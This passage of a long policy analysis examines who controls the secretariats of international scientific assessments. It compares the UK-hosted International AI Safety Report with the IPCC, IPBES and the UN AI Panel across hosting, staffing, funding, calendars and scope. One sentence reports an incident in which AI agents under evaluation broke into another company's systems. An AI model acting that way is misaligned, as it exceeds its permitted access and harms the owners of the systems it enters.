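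The panel's future is also uncertain. Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly "may" use its review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for 2027 during its eighty-second session, to decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. The members' three-year terms run until early 2029, so the Assembly could change or end the panel's mandate while its first members are still in office. The word "may" suggests that the panel would carry on if the Assembly made no decision.

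A review of this kind is reasonable for a new institution, and all UN member states will make the decision, rather than the office that hosts the staff. But the panel's members will be writing their 2027 report not long before governments can vote on whether the panel continues. The secretariat's staff are likely to be at least as aware of that date as the scientists, since the panel is part of their job.

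### Who can instruct, move or end each secretariat

| Body | Host | Who can instruct the secretariat | Who can move or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report | UK government (AISI), with a smaller team at Mila | AISI's managers and, above them, ministers; the chair can ask but has no written power over staff | The UK government, which has promised to stay until countries agree on an international home |
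| IPCC | WMO, jointly with UNEP | The heads of WMO and UNEP; the plenary, bureau and executive committee can assign tasks | WMO and UNEP, acting together |
| IPBES | UNEP | The plenary on policy and programme; UNEP on administration | Probably the plenary, which asked UNEP to provide it |
| UN AI Panel | UN digital office, with ITU and UNESCO members | The Secretary-General; the panel can request support | The Secretary-General can reassign the staff; the General Assembly can end the panel |

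IPBES is the only one of the four where the body that owns the assessment has a written right to direct the staff. On paper, the chair of the Report and the members of the UN AI Panel both control the findings but depend on the goodwill of the staff's employer, which they cannot instruct.

The UN hosts are still under wider scrutiny than a single ministry. Even the Secretary-General, who could act alone in instructing the UN AI Panel's staff, has to keep the confidence of member states that disagree about AI. Improper pressure is possible at the UN too, but someone with different interests is more likely to find out and object.

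A host's influence depends on how closely its staff work on the text as well as on its formal control, and AISI's staff work more closely on the Report than the IPCC's staff do on theirs. If the Report's secretariat moved to a UN agency on the IPCC's terms and kept its current duties, that agency would therefore have more scope to influence the content than WMO has ever had over IPCC reports.

### What UN hosting does not remove

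Hosting a secretariat at a UN body changes who employs the staff, but much of the money still comes from governments, which can withhold it or fail to agree on how to spend it.

Governments could not agree on a 2027 budget for the IPCC at their October 2026 plenary in Addis Ababa, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the result as a "serious funding crisis". They also failed, for the sixth time, to agree on when to publish the next set of reports, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. It resumed online in December, and early on the 4th governments agreed on a 2027 budget and put off the decision on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* puts the budget at $11.7 million.

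Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on physical science, told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that the IPCC's announcement was "misleading", according to Carbon Brief. He accepted that the work could continue, but only under very difficult conditions.

If December's talks had failed, WMO could have done little to rescue the programme. Under the IPCC's financial procedures, the plenary authorises the Secretary to spend from the trust fund by adopting a budget. Without one, WMO would still have had to pay for the Secretary and the office, and UNEP for the Deputy, but the Secretary would have had no approved budget for the meetings and travel that an assessment needs. The budget requires consensus, so a few determined governments can block it.

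AISI's secretariat avoids this problem because it needs money from only one treasury and does not have to win other governments' consent every year. This is an argument for a national host, particularly for a report that has to keep up with AI research. But if the UK loses interest, the Report has no other members obliged to step in.

Member states can also leave. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that directs US agencies to withdraw from 66 organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES, as soon as possible. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), states that agencies are to stop participating in and funding the listed bodies.

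The memorandum places the IPCC and IPBES under the heading "Non-United Nations Organizations". This agrees with the advice of the UN's own lawyers on IPBES, but conflicts with the position WMO and UNEP took in 2012, when they insisted that the IPCC was part of their own institutional arrangements. WMO and UNEP are not on the list. The US government could therefore leave the assessment and stay in the organisations that host it, so a UN host's broad membership does not guarantee broad membership in the bodies it houses.

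The IPCC's governing principles open participation to every member country of WMO or the UN and set no procedure for withdrawal. In practice, a government leaves by ceasing to attend and pay, and it can return by resuming both. A later US administration would not need anyone's permission to rejoin.

The financial damage is probably worse for IPBES. According to figures Biermann cites, the US was one of only four main donors to the IPBES secretariat, while the IPCC had seventeen. The figures do not give the American share, but a gap is easier to fill when more donors remain. The IPCC may also lose money indirectly, because the UN climate convention contributes to its trust fund and is also on the American list. However, if the US keeps paying its dues to WMO, some American money will still help pay for the IPCC's Secretary and office.

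There is only weak evidence that the US caused the IPCC's budget crisis. A missing contribution can leave a fund short, but in Addis Ababa governments failed to reach consensus, and a government that doesn't attend can't block consensus.

Withdrawal does not remove a country's citizens from the work either. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that the IPCC's interim Secretary in October 2026 was an American, Ko Barrett. Barrett answers to WMO and UNEP, so the US withdrawal did not end the appointment. American researchers can also get help securing nominations for the current round of reports from an alliance of US academic institutions hosted by the American Geophysical Union, according to AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*.

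The UN AI Panel and the UN offices that staff it do not appear in the January memorandum. A government cannot withdraw from the panel, because the panel's members are individuals and its parent body is the General Assembly. A government could still try to weaken it in other ways, such as declining to contribute or arguing at the 2027 review that the mandate should lapse.

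## Staffing: who hires, pays and can dismiss

Hosting terms settle who may instruct a secretariat, but its staff also have reason to listen to whoever decides their pay, appraisals and next job. AISI decides all three for most of the Report's secretariat. The 2026 edition lists AISI's nine secretariat staff and Mila's five alphabetically and without job titles, so an outsider can't tell who runs the team.

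### The civil servants

A host's influence over staff starts with the job description. Some time after the interim edition of May 2024, AISI advertised for three "experienced policy officials" in *Senior Policy Adviser, International AI Safety Report (AI Safety Institute)*. One would manage the project, setting the writers' timetable, running the budget, and recruiting writers and senior advisers where the team lacked expertise. Another would help design the peer review process, plan the publicity and deal with Bengio's lab. The third would look after the international group of scientists and officials, and help develop a proposal for the Report's long-term future.

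Most of this matches the 2024 procedures, but one duty goes beyond them. The official who dealt with Bengio's lab would also advise and seek input from several people in the British government, including the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of DSIT. The procedures give ministers no part in the Report's content. AISI may only have meant that the official should discuss launch plans and spending with the minister, as any ministry would expect, and the advert lists the duty under "stakeholder engagement", not drafting. But AISI set no limit on what the minister's input could cover, and the advert mentions no other country's minister.

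Civil service rules stop ministers from simply giving these jobs to allies. Officials must recruit on merit through fair and open competition, and the same rule appears in a 2026 advert for a more senior post, AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. AISI's director chaired the selection panel for that post, and the other members were senior people from across the ministry. More junior managers probably choose the secretariat's staff, again without giving Bengio or the advisory panel a formal say.

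The 2026 post was open to British and Irish nationals, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and some European and Turkish nationals. If AISI follows the same rules for the secretariat, as civil service employers normally do, it can't hire most citizens of China, Japan, Brazil or Indonesia, whose governments each nominate a member of the advisory panel. Even if British staff treat reviewers from those countries fairly, they may miss the point of a comment that someone from the reviewer's own country would have understood.

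AISI appraises its staff using compulsory feedback from colleagues, and panels compare ratings across teams. Bengio could presumably submit feedback on the people he works with, but AISI decides the rating. An official who spent the year chasing chapter drafts therefore competes for ratings with colleagues who tested models or briefed ministers, and has some incentive to do what AISI's managers value. This need not harm the Report's independence, because managers who want a well-regarded Report will value staff who prevent ministers from influencing the text.

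AISI also plans its own workforce and must stay within an annual budget. It had about 250 staff in spring 2026, and the nine credited in the Report were less than 4 percent of them. Managers could move two or three of the nine to other projects without explaining it to any other government, and a transfer attracts much less attention than a dismissal. They could also assign extra staff to the Report before a deadline, which a small stand-alone secretariat could not do.

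The ministry, in turn, recruits AISI's director. In a 2026 advert for the job, DSIT asked for someone able to operate "at the highest levels of government and international diplomacy". The director, who heads the secretariat's management line, therefore also has diplomatic work to do for Britain.

### The chair's appointment and the writers' pay

Ministers appoint the chair too. DSIT's procurement notice *International Resource* (2025) describes Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment", which in British practice means a minister can choose someone without open competition. The Secretary of State agreed to extend the appointment by 12 months for the 2026 edition. A minister who disliked one edition could therefore decline to renew the chair's appointment for the next.

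This threat is probably weak while Bengio is chair. He has a university post and doesn't need the role. Much of the Report's standing comes from his reputation, so removing him would embarrass the UK. A less famous successor would lose more by being removed.

It is also unclear which minister would now decide. Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State, left office on the day the new prime minister took over in July 2026, just before DSIT was abolished. The choice presumably passes to a minister in the Cabinet Office, which took over responsibility for AISI.

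The writers are further from the ministry. DSIT explained in the 2025 notice that AISI needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who write the Report, along with designers, proofreaders and a copy-editor. It chose Mila, Bengio's own institute, because it considered it essential that the writers be accountable to him, and a contract with Mila created a direct link. The ministry thus deliberately put another employer between itself and the writers, so a writer whose section annoyed British officials would not have to ask them for the next contract.

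DSIT still supplies the money. Its contract with Mila was worth £720,000, and in the award notice DSIT expected it to run from June 2025 to the end of March 2026, the month after the edition came out. The UK government had signed an earlier £200,000 contract with Mila in August 2024. It awarded both without competition, on the grounds that only Mila could do the work.

Those notices don't commit the UK to paying for another edition, so it can reconsider each time. The larger contract came to about 1 percent of AISI's annual funding. Ending it would save little, but the government could do so without much argument at home.

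### What Mila's share changes

No British manager can appraise or reassign Mila's five staff in the secretariat. If someone in London pressed an AISI official to suppress a reviewer's comment, a colleague in Montreal might notice and tell Bengio. This is perhaps the best safeguard in the staffing arrangements, but it works only if the Montreal staff see the same comments as the AISI staff.

Mila's role also makes the secretariat more dependent on the chair. Mila's staff profiles *Jonathan Barry* and *Cassidy MacNeil* list Barry as Bengio's director of policy and MacNeil as head of operations in Bengio's office. Both are among the five Mila staff in the 2026 edition. Bengio already has the final say over the text, so their presence gives him no extra formal power. But a secretariat has to bring its chair unwelcome comments, and people who work for the chair may be slower to do so, which would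 weaken a check on how he uses his power.

Bengio's office also has its own policy aims. Mila's advert for an adviser, *Conseiller, Politiques IA et Sciences pour le Pr. Y Bengio*, lists turning principles into legislative proposals and public advocacy campaigns among the duties. The adviser would report to the director of policy. The Report is not allowed to recommend policies, so Barry helps to run a policy-neutral assessment while directing policy for a chair with strong public views on AI risk. Nothing suggests that the advocacy has affected the Report, and AISI's staff, who don't work for Bengio, are well placed to object if it ever does.

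Mila had several roles in the process, which may concern readers who distrust it. It recruited writers for the first edition, and its *Call for applications* invited people to draft sections of one to ten pages. It then held the contract for the writers of the 2026 edition and supplied more than a third of the secretariat. According to Mila, several people from the institute also contributed to the UN AI Panel's preliminary report, which Bengio co-chaired. DSIT recorded in a 2025 notice that it had prepared a conflicts assessment for the contract, but the notice does not include the contents. An obvious subject for the assessment would be that the minister's chosen chair had founded the institute receiving the money.

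Mila could not easily keep the Report going if the UK withdrew. The 2025 notice does not list secretariat staff among the people the contract covers, so Mila may pay its five secretariat members itself and could perhaps keep them on. It would still need new funding for the writers and replacements for the nine people in London.

### Who employs the heads of the IPCC and IPBES secretariats

At the UN-hosted bodies, the host employs the top official as well. WMO and UNEP appoint the IPCC's two most senior staff, but the IPCC's elected chair helps recruit and appraise them. Bengio has no equivalent written role at AISI, even though he has much more control over the text of his report than the IPCC chair has over the IPCC's.

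The head of the IPBES secretariat works for UNEP but answers to the plenary on policy and programme. A head who followed the plenary's instructions against UNEP's wishes would be acting within the rules, but might still worry about whether UNEP would renew their contract.

UN employment offers one protection that AISI's staff lack. The UN Charter forbids UN staff, including UNEP's, to seek or take instructions from any government. AISI's staff are British civil servants, who must be honest and objective but work for ministers. An AISI official could cite the civil service's standards of conduct to refuse a minister's improper request about the Report, but could not claim that the minister had no right to give instructions.

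### Technical support units

The IPCC's technical support units are the closest precedent for AISI's position. Two co-chairs lead each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the developed country's government normally pays for the unit (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*).

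The authors are mostly volunteers. The geoscientist Richard Alley said in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work* that they can spend hundreds of hours on a report while keeping up their teaching and research. The unit's staff handle meetings, graphics and editing that the authors would otherwise have to take on.

Having two co-chairs spreads the risk of national hosting because the government that pays for the unit supplies only one of them. The other can object if the staff favour the government that pays them. A unit can also have a branch in the second co-chair's country, with its own donors. Each working group has a separate unit, so a government that pulls out disrupts only one of the assessment's three volumes, whereas the Report has one main host for everything.

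### The American cut of 2025

The United States strained this arrangement in February 2025. Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, co-chaired Working Group III, which assesses ways of limiting climate change, with Joy Jacqueline Pereira of Malaysia. The Biden administration had committed roughly $1.5 million to the group's unit, according to *NASA cuts off international climate science support* (2025), and NASA provided the staff through a contract. Nine of the unit's ten staff were American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*.

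From 14 February, the Trump administration barred the unit's staff from IPCC work, though they kept their jobs at first. News that NASA had terminated the contract came a few days before IPCC governments met in Hangzhou, China, on 24 February. The administration also stopped US officials, including Calvin, from attending the meeting.

Keating and colleagues report that a NASA spokesperson attributed the end of the contract to guidance on eliminating "non-essential consulting contracts". NASA's own leadership reportedly made the decision, rather than the federal programme that usually coordinates American contributions. A general savings drive could explain ending the contract, but not why officials had to miss the meeting. Together, the two decisions look more like a retreat from the IPCC than routine cost-cutting.

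Losing the unit was bound to delay Working Group III, according to Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting*. Governments meeting in Hangzhou still agreed outlines for all three main volumes, including 15 chapters for Working Group III. They failed to agree on a timetable, but they had already failed twice in 2024, so there is little reason to blame the missing staff. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said nobody in the meeting had mentioned the American absence, the first in the IPCC's history.

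Replacing the unit was less straightforward. The unit already had a branch in Malaysia, which the US, Norway and New Zealand had helped to set up. Skea pointed to this branch, said the IPCC was free to depart from past practice, and hoped for "creative solutions". Frank Jotzo, an Australian economist who had been a lead author for the working group, expected other developed countries to pay for the unit, with the posts based either in those countries or in Malaysia.

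Other governments had stepped in before, increasing their contributions after the first Trump administration cut American funding in 2017, even though the US had provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions since 1988. But staff are harder to replace than money, because a new team has to learn the work and get to know the authors, while another treasury can send a payment within weeks. Neither the March account by Keating and colleagues nor Inside Climate News's that August identifies a government that took over the American part of the unit. The Malaysian branch had survived, but the cut may have left the working group short of staff for some time.

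Universities and donors took on some of the other work the US government had dropped. The university alliance hosted by the American Geophysical Union took over nominating authors after the State Department cancelled the official process. Philanthropists paid for Americans writing a separate report on cities to attend meetings in person. By August 2025, Working Group III had 222 scientists, including 15 Americans besides Calvin.

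Calvin stayed as well, although the administration had fired her from NASA. Skea said he could see no route to her leaving the role. The IPCC's governments elect the co-chairs, so her employer could take away her salary and staff but not her position. The UK, by contrast, has no power over Bengio's university job but can let his chairmanship lapse.

There is no sign that the US gained influence over the working group's findings by cutting the unit. It gave up the close view of the work that a host normally has, so a host that wanted to change the text would do better to keep paying the staff. The episode is therefore better evidence that a national host can disrupt an assessment than that it can influence its findings.

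Having two co-chairs also gave less protection than it seemed to, because almost all the staff were attached to one of them. The Report has a similar weakness, since the UK employs most of its secretariat and pays for its writers. A sudden British withdrawal would probably do more damage than the American one did, because the Report has no other working groups that could continue and no second government already paying for part of the team.

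### The argument from expertise

The main argument for accepting these risks is that AISI knows the subject. Pouget and colleagues judged that such a knowledgeable secretariat was a "significant boon" to the first report and would be hard to reproduce within the UN system. They thought the UN would have to spread its resources over a wider range of AI issues. Partly for this reason, they recommended that an organisation outside the UN host the report on advanced AI, but they wanted a permanent international home rather than the UK.

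AISI's hiring record supports the claim about knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government despite paying less than private companies, and note that AI safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools. Staff with such colleagues can quickly find out whether a reviewer has spotted a serious error in a passage on cyberattacks or merely dislikes it. They are also more likely to know of a researcher who finished the relevant experiment last month. An office that depends on published CVs and formal nominations would often learn of such work too late for an annual report.

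How much this helped the Report is harder to establish. Pouget and colleagues gave no examples of what the secretariat's expertise had improved, and they wrote in August 2024, when only the interim edition existed. Two of them, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, are also in the writing group of the 2026 edition. This suggests they know the field well, but it also means they are not detached judges of the process.

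AISI's job adverts for the three secretariat posts sought policy officials, whose duties were mostly planning, budgets, recruitment and liaison. Colleagues elsewhere in AISI seem to have most of the scientific knowledge, and the secretariat can consult them. A different host could arrange some of this access through secondments or a formal agreement with AISI. But its staff would find it harder to ask those colleagues quick, informal questions, which may be very useful for a report on a fast-moving subject.

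Technical knowledge can also reach an assessment through its authors. The UN AI Panel got help from Bengio and others at Mila without needing an expert UN office. But its members have other jobs and can't check every comment or citation themselves, so a secretariat that understands the material saves them more time than one that can only forward it.

The same knowledge makes it easier for a host to influence the findings. An office that doesn't understand a passage on model testing can delay it, but would struggle to suggest a subtle change that weakens it. Colleagues at AISI could easily do so if they wanted to. Pouget and colleagues rated a possible network of AI safety institutes only "mixed" on independence, because government-funded institutes are still subject to domestic interests and political influence.

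## Timing and scope: who sets the calendar and the questions

The 2024 procedures give the chair of the Report the final say over its scope, but not over its timing. In the same document, the UK government scheduled the first two publications for the second and fourth quarters of 2024.

### The Report's dates

| Publication | Date | Summit it preceded |
|---|---|---|
| Interim edition | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, the following week |
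| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | None close by |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | None close by |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | Delhi, later that month |

The interim edition met its written deadline. For the full edition, the UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in first ever independent, international* (2024) gave two deadlines: the end of 2024 and the summit that France was to host. The full edition came out about four weeks after the date in the Report's own procedures, but before the summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

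The 2026 edition had no published schedule. In November 2025 Bengio said it would come out in early 2026, before India's summit, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). It came out on 3 February, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) again presented it as material for the coming summit.

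The summits therefore seem to have set the dates to within a few weeks. The UK co-hosted the first, in Seoul, with South Korea, but France and India hosted the next two. A minister from each of those two countries also wrote a foreword, Chappaz jointly with Kyle in 2025 and Ashwini Vaishnaw in 2026. Narayan, in another foreword to the 2026 edition, described the Delhi summit as "where this Report will be showcased".

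The UK originally decided, at Bletchley, to tie the Report to summits. No published document identifies who chose the exact publication date or the cutoff for new evidence. AISI's job advert listed setting the writers' timetable as a task for a member of the secretariat, so the staff probably proposed these dates and Bengio agreed to them.

The two Key Updates, short reports on recent developments, had no summit deadline and look more like the initiative of the chair and writers. The foreword to the first, reposted as *国际人工智能安全报告:首次关键更新* (2025), explains that AI moves too quickly for a single yearly publication because important changes sometimes come within weeks. The technology blog intltechventures (2025) dates the first update to 15 October, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates the second to 25 November.

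### What a summit deadline does to the text

The clearest timing problem so far arose with the first full edition, whose writing period ended on 5 December 2024, 55 days before publication. During those 55 days, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note before the UK government published the edition in January. He wrote that o3 had passed a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach, and warned that the edition's risk assessments predated these gains.

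A later summit would not have solved this problem. With a cutoff one month later, the report could have covered o3 but would still have missed R1, a cheaper reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January. The length of the gap between writing and publication matters more than the date of the summit, and reviewing, editing and translating more than 200 pages takes weeks whoever hosts the staff. The Key Updates are a sensible remedy because a shorter text needs less reviewing, editing and translation.

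The first deadline also affected who was consulted before publication. The interim edition came out about six months after Bletchley. According to the press release, the final report would "now take on evidence from industry, civil society" and others, which implies that much of this consultation had to wait. Fewer outsiders had examined the text delegates had in Seoul than would examine the one for Paris.

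A report published a week or two before a summit may come too late to change much there, since governments usually negotiate the declarations well in advance. It can still inform speeches and press coverage, and officials can use it afterwards.

A public deadline does help protect independence, though. Journalists and foreign officials expected the Report before the Paris and Delhi summits, so they would have noticed if a minister had held it back. The Key Updates lack this protection, and hardly anyone outside the project would have known if AISI had delayed the October update until December. The internal cut-off is even more vulnerable, because a host could set it a few days earlier to exclude an awkward result. There is no sign that AISI has done this, and the 2025 edition did at least disclose its cut-off date.

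### The IPCC's calendar

The IPCC's member governments, rather than WMO as host, set the calendar in plenary. This decision used to be routine. At a session in Peru, the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda said that governments do not normally negotiate the timeline, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

The present dispute dates from January 2024. The UN climate convention had invited the IPCC to align its seventh assessment with the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024) records that many delegations gave alignment priority, while others were very uneasy about it. Governments agreed on which reports to produce, but not on when all three main volumes should appear.

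One group of countries wants all three volumes in time for the stocktake, so that the next national climate targets can use current science. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in asking for later publication of the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions, according to Carbon Brief. They argue that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. Bomzan adds that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, which leaves less than three years for the work. Opponents of the faster schedule also say that fitting the science to a political process would politicise it.

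In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven possible timetables to four. Under two of them, all three volumes would come out between April and October 2028. Another would delay the volume on cutting emissions until February 2029, and the fourth would delay both that volume and the one on impacts until 2029. Even on the two faster timetables, only the physical science volume would come out before the technical phase ends, so the countries pressing for speed would gain less than one would expect from their argument.

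The delay has probably ruled out publishing everything in 2028. Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said that this would require a decision by the end of 2026, and governments missed that deadline when they deferred the decision on the timetable to March. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted a later date have got much of what they asked for without persuading the others. The consensus rule favours them, because a failure to agree also postpones the reports.

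Vautard told the Peru session that the uncertainty was stressful for authors and for researchers who want to submit work for the assessment. Varadhan (2026) warns in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* that countries may have to plan their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as how far some warming could be reversed.

The calendar therefore remains political even when the host does not control it. The Report has come out in time for every summit it was meant for, partly because no group of governments can block its schedule. However, outsiders can find out which countries objected to the IPCC's schedule and why, whereas they might learn only the new date if AISI postponed an edition.

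### The UN AI Panel's first year

The UN AI Panel's main deadline is the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first of which was due to open in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The Secretary-General proposed the panel's members on 4 February and their terms began on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* (2026).

The panel first met on 3 March and published its report 120 days later, on 1 July, taking about two-thirds of the time the Report's interim edition took. In April, when *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) described the panel's work, the panel was still preparing for its first meeting in person.

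The United Nations had promised an "inaugural annual report" for July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead published a *Preliminary Report*, which the accompanying release described as initial work before a first comprehensive report in 2027. The executive summary is available in all six official UN languages, but the full text is only in English and French. Calling the report preliminary was a reasonable way to meet a date the panel could not move, since its 40 members have other jobs and had only four months to assess a whole field. The panel will have about ten months for the next report, which has to be ready for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

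The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more freedom over its thematic briefs, because it chooses their topics. It issued the first as an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week. The brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

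In UN usage, that label usually means that the organisation's editors have not finished editing a text, so it does not imply that the science went unreviewed. Still, a quick brief on one recent incident is more likely to need correcting than an annual synthesis. The panel accepted that risk and gained an audience of heads of government for a brief suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

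It is unclear whether the members or the secretariat proposed the date. The UN digital office handled press enquiries and has an interest in publicizing the UN's AI work that week. The members also had a good reason to publish then, so the timing alone is poor evidence of the host's influence.

### AISI's new name

Influence over scope is harder to detect than influence over dates, because a topic that never enters the outline leaves no deleted text behind. Governments agree the outline of each IPCC volume in plenary, as IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline* reports they did in Hangzhou. The General Assembly confined the UN AI Panel to non-military uses of AI and let it choose its questions within that limit. The Report's chair decides its scope in private, with advice from the secretariat.

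The 2026 edition allows a rare test of whether that advice matters, because AISI announced a narrower focus a year before the Report did. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech in Munich. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

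Accounts differ on how much this changed the institute's work. Kyle said in the same announcement that the work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the institute's staff had always had. But Meyer (2025) reported that the institute had also worked on societal risks, including misinformation and bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned".

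In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said that other DSIT programmes were dealing with bias and that he had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country. A minister can evidently change what AISI works on by telling it to. The procedures give ministers no such power over the Report, but the people who advise its chair work at AISI.

### What the 2026 edition left out

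The 2026 edition covers "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that this scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also dealt with "bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Two more subjects no longer have their own sections: the gap between countries in AI research, and the concentration of the AI market in a few firms. The sections on these six subjects took up nearly 40 pages in 2025.

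In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation" and to the aim of making the Report complement other efforts, including the UN AI Panel. He adds that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for emerging risks because they are so uncertain.

The rival hypothesis is that AISI's new focus caused the narrowing. The timing is consistent with this, since planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025 and AISI was renamed that February. If the staff's advice influenced the scope, the edition's contents should match AISI's priorities more closely than they match the Report's own definition of emerging risks.

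| Subject | In the 2026 edition | Expected from a security focus? | Expected from a focus on emerging risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Dropped | Yes, and the government named it | Yes, since older systems have it too |
| Privacy | Dropped | Probably | Probably, for the same reason |
| Copyright | Dropped | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental impact | Dropped | Yes | Doubtful, since the largest models use the most energy |
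| Labour market | Kept | No | Yes |
| Human autonomy | Added | Partly | Yes |

Both explanations fit most of the table, so the match on bias is weaker evidence than it first looks. The government did not mention privacy, copyright or the environment when it renamed AISI. A security focus would exclude them, but it should also have excluded the labour market chapter, which remained.

The chapter on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions, had no counterpart in 2025. A host pushing the Report towards weapons and crime would be unlikely to have asked for it. But it is weaker evidence against such pressure than the labour chapter, because the AI Security Institute was still publishing research under the heading "Human Influence" in June 2026, and its staff may have welcomed the subject.

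The government's account, if accurate, also counts against the hypothesis. Ian Hogarth, then AISI's chair, said that the institute had concentrated on security from the start. If so, AISI had the same priorities when its staff ran the 2025 edition, which had a full section on bias. If Meyer's account is closer to the truth, this argument is much weaker.

### Problems with the Report's explanation

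The Report's reasons are fairly sound, but each leaves something unexplained. The UN AI Panel did take up several of the dropped subjects. Its preliminary report covers seven domains, one of which includes environmental effects and another human rights, information and democracy. Bengio's team also had a good way to learn about the UN's plans, because the UN's nominee to the advisory panel for the 2025 edition was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN AI Panel's secretariat.

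The Report's planners left subjects to the UN panel before it existed. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, a month after the Report's planning phase ended, and appointed its members nine days after the 2026 edition came out. UN members had committed to creating a panel in 2024, so the planners could expect one, but they could not know what it would choose to cover.

The consultation is harder still to assess, because the foreword does not identify who took part or what they asked for. Dozens of governments, companies and civil-society groups reviewed the draft, but reviewers see a draft only after the main decisions on scope have been made. A summary of the consultation responses would have been easy to publish and would have made the explanation much stronger.

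The 2026 edition also conflicts with the 2024 principles, under which reports "should aim to be comprehensive" about the risks of the AI systems they cover. It covers the same general-purpose systems as the previous edition and deliberately omits some of their risks. That may well be a better use of the writers' time, but it is a change of principle, and the review of the principles that was due before this edition would have been the natural place to explain it.

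The narrowing could also have happened without pressure from AISI. Bengio has long been publicly worried about loss of control and misuse, and may simply have wanted more space for them. The Report's remit was also never very wide. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), which published the study by Pouget and colleagues, described it as designed with a narrow scope. The two decisions may even share a cause, since Kyle justified AISI's focus by pointing to a clear rise in capabilities relevant to national security, and the Report's writers were following the same trend.

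The Report may also have influenced AISI. In his letter, Kyle argued for studying future risks, citing the 2025 edition's warning that risks could come from AI models themselves and not only from people misusing them. If the chair and the host already agreed on priorities, neither would have needed to pressure the other.

The Report's own explanation is more likely than a decision driven by AISI, mainly because of the labour chapter. But one chapter is weak evidence, and both explanations could be partly true. The secretariat could have wanted to cut the material on bias for its own reasons, and Bengio could have agreed for different ones.

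### The records that would settle it

A series of dated outlines for the 2026 edition would be the most useful record. If an outline from before 14 February 2025 already lacked a section on bias, the renaming could not have caused the cut, although AISI could still have pressed for it earlier. If the section disappeared in March, the next step would be to find out who proposed removing it.

The secretariat's written advice to Bengio on scope would be more direct evidence, as would any messages about it between AISI's managers, the minister's office and Mila. A paper from AISI's staff recommending the cut because bias no longer fitted the institute's work would strongly support the hypothesis. There would be strong evidence against it if a memo showed that Bengio or his advisers proposed the "emerging risks" definition first and the staff only worked out the details.

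The consultation responses and the advisory panel's minutes would help show whether the official explanation is right. If most governments asked for a shorter report on frontier risks, the narrowing had wide support, whatever AISI wanted. If many asked to keep bias and the environment, Bengio was still entitled to overrule them, but "extensive consultation" would poorly explain why those subjects were dropped. People can use the UK's freedom of information law to request papers the government holds, though officials may be able to withhold policy advice and material that could harm relations with other countries. Bengio and the secretariat could publish a summary of the responses and minutes without waiting for a request.

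## Review and publication: who can change or withhold the text

Once the chair has settled the scope and the writers have a draft, a host that wanted different findings would have to change the text or prevent its publication. The secretariat would have chances to do either, because it handles the draft at almost every stage between the writers and the public.

### From draft to final wording

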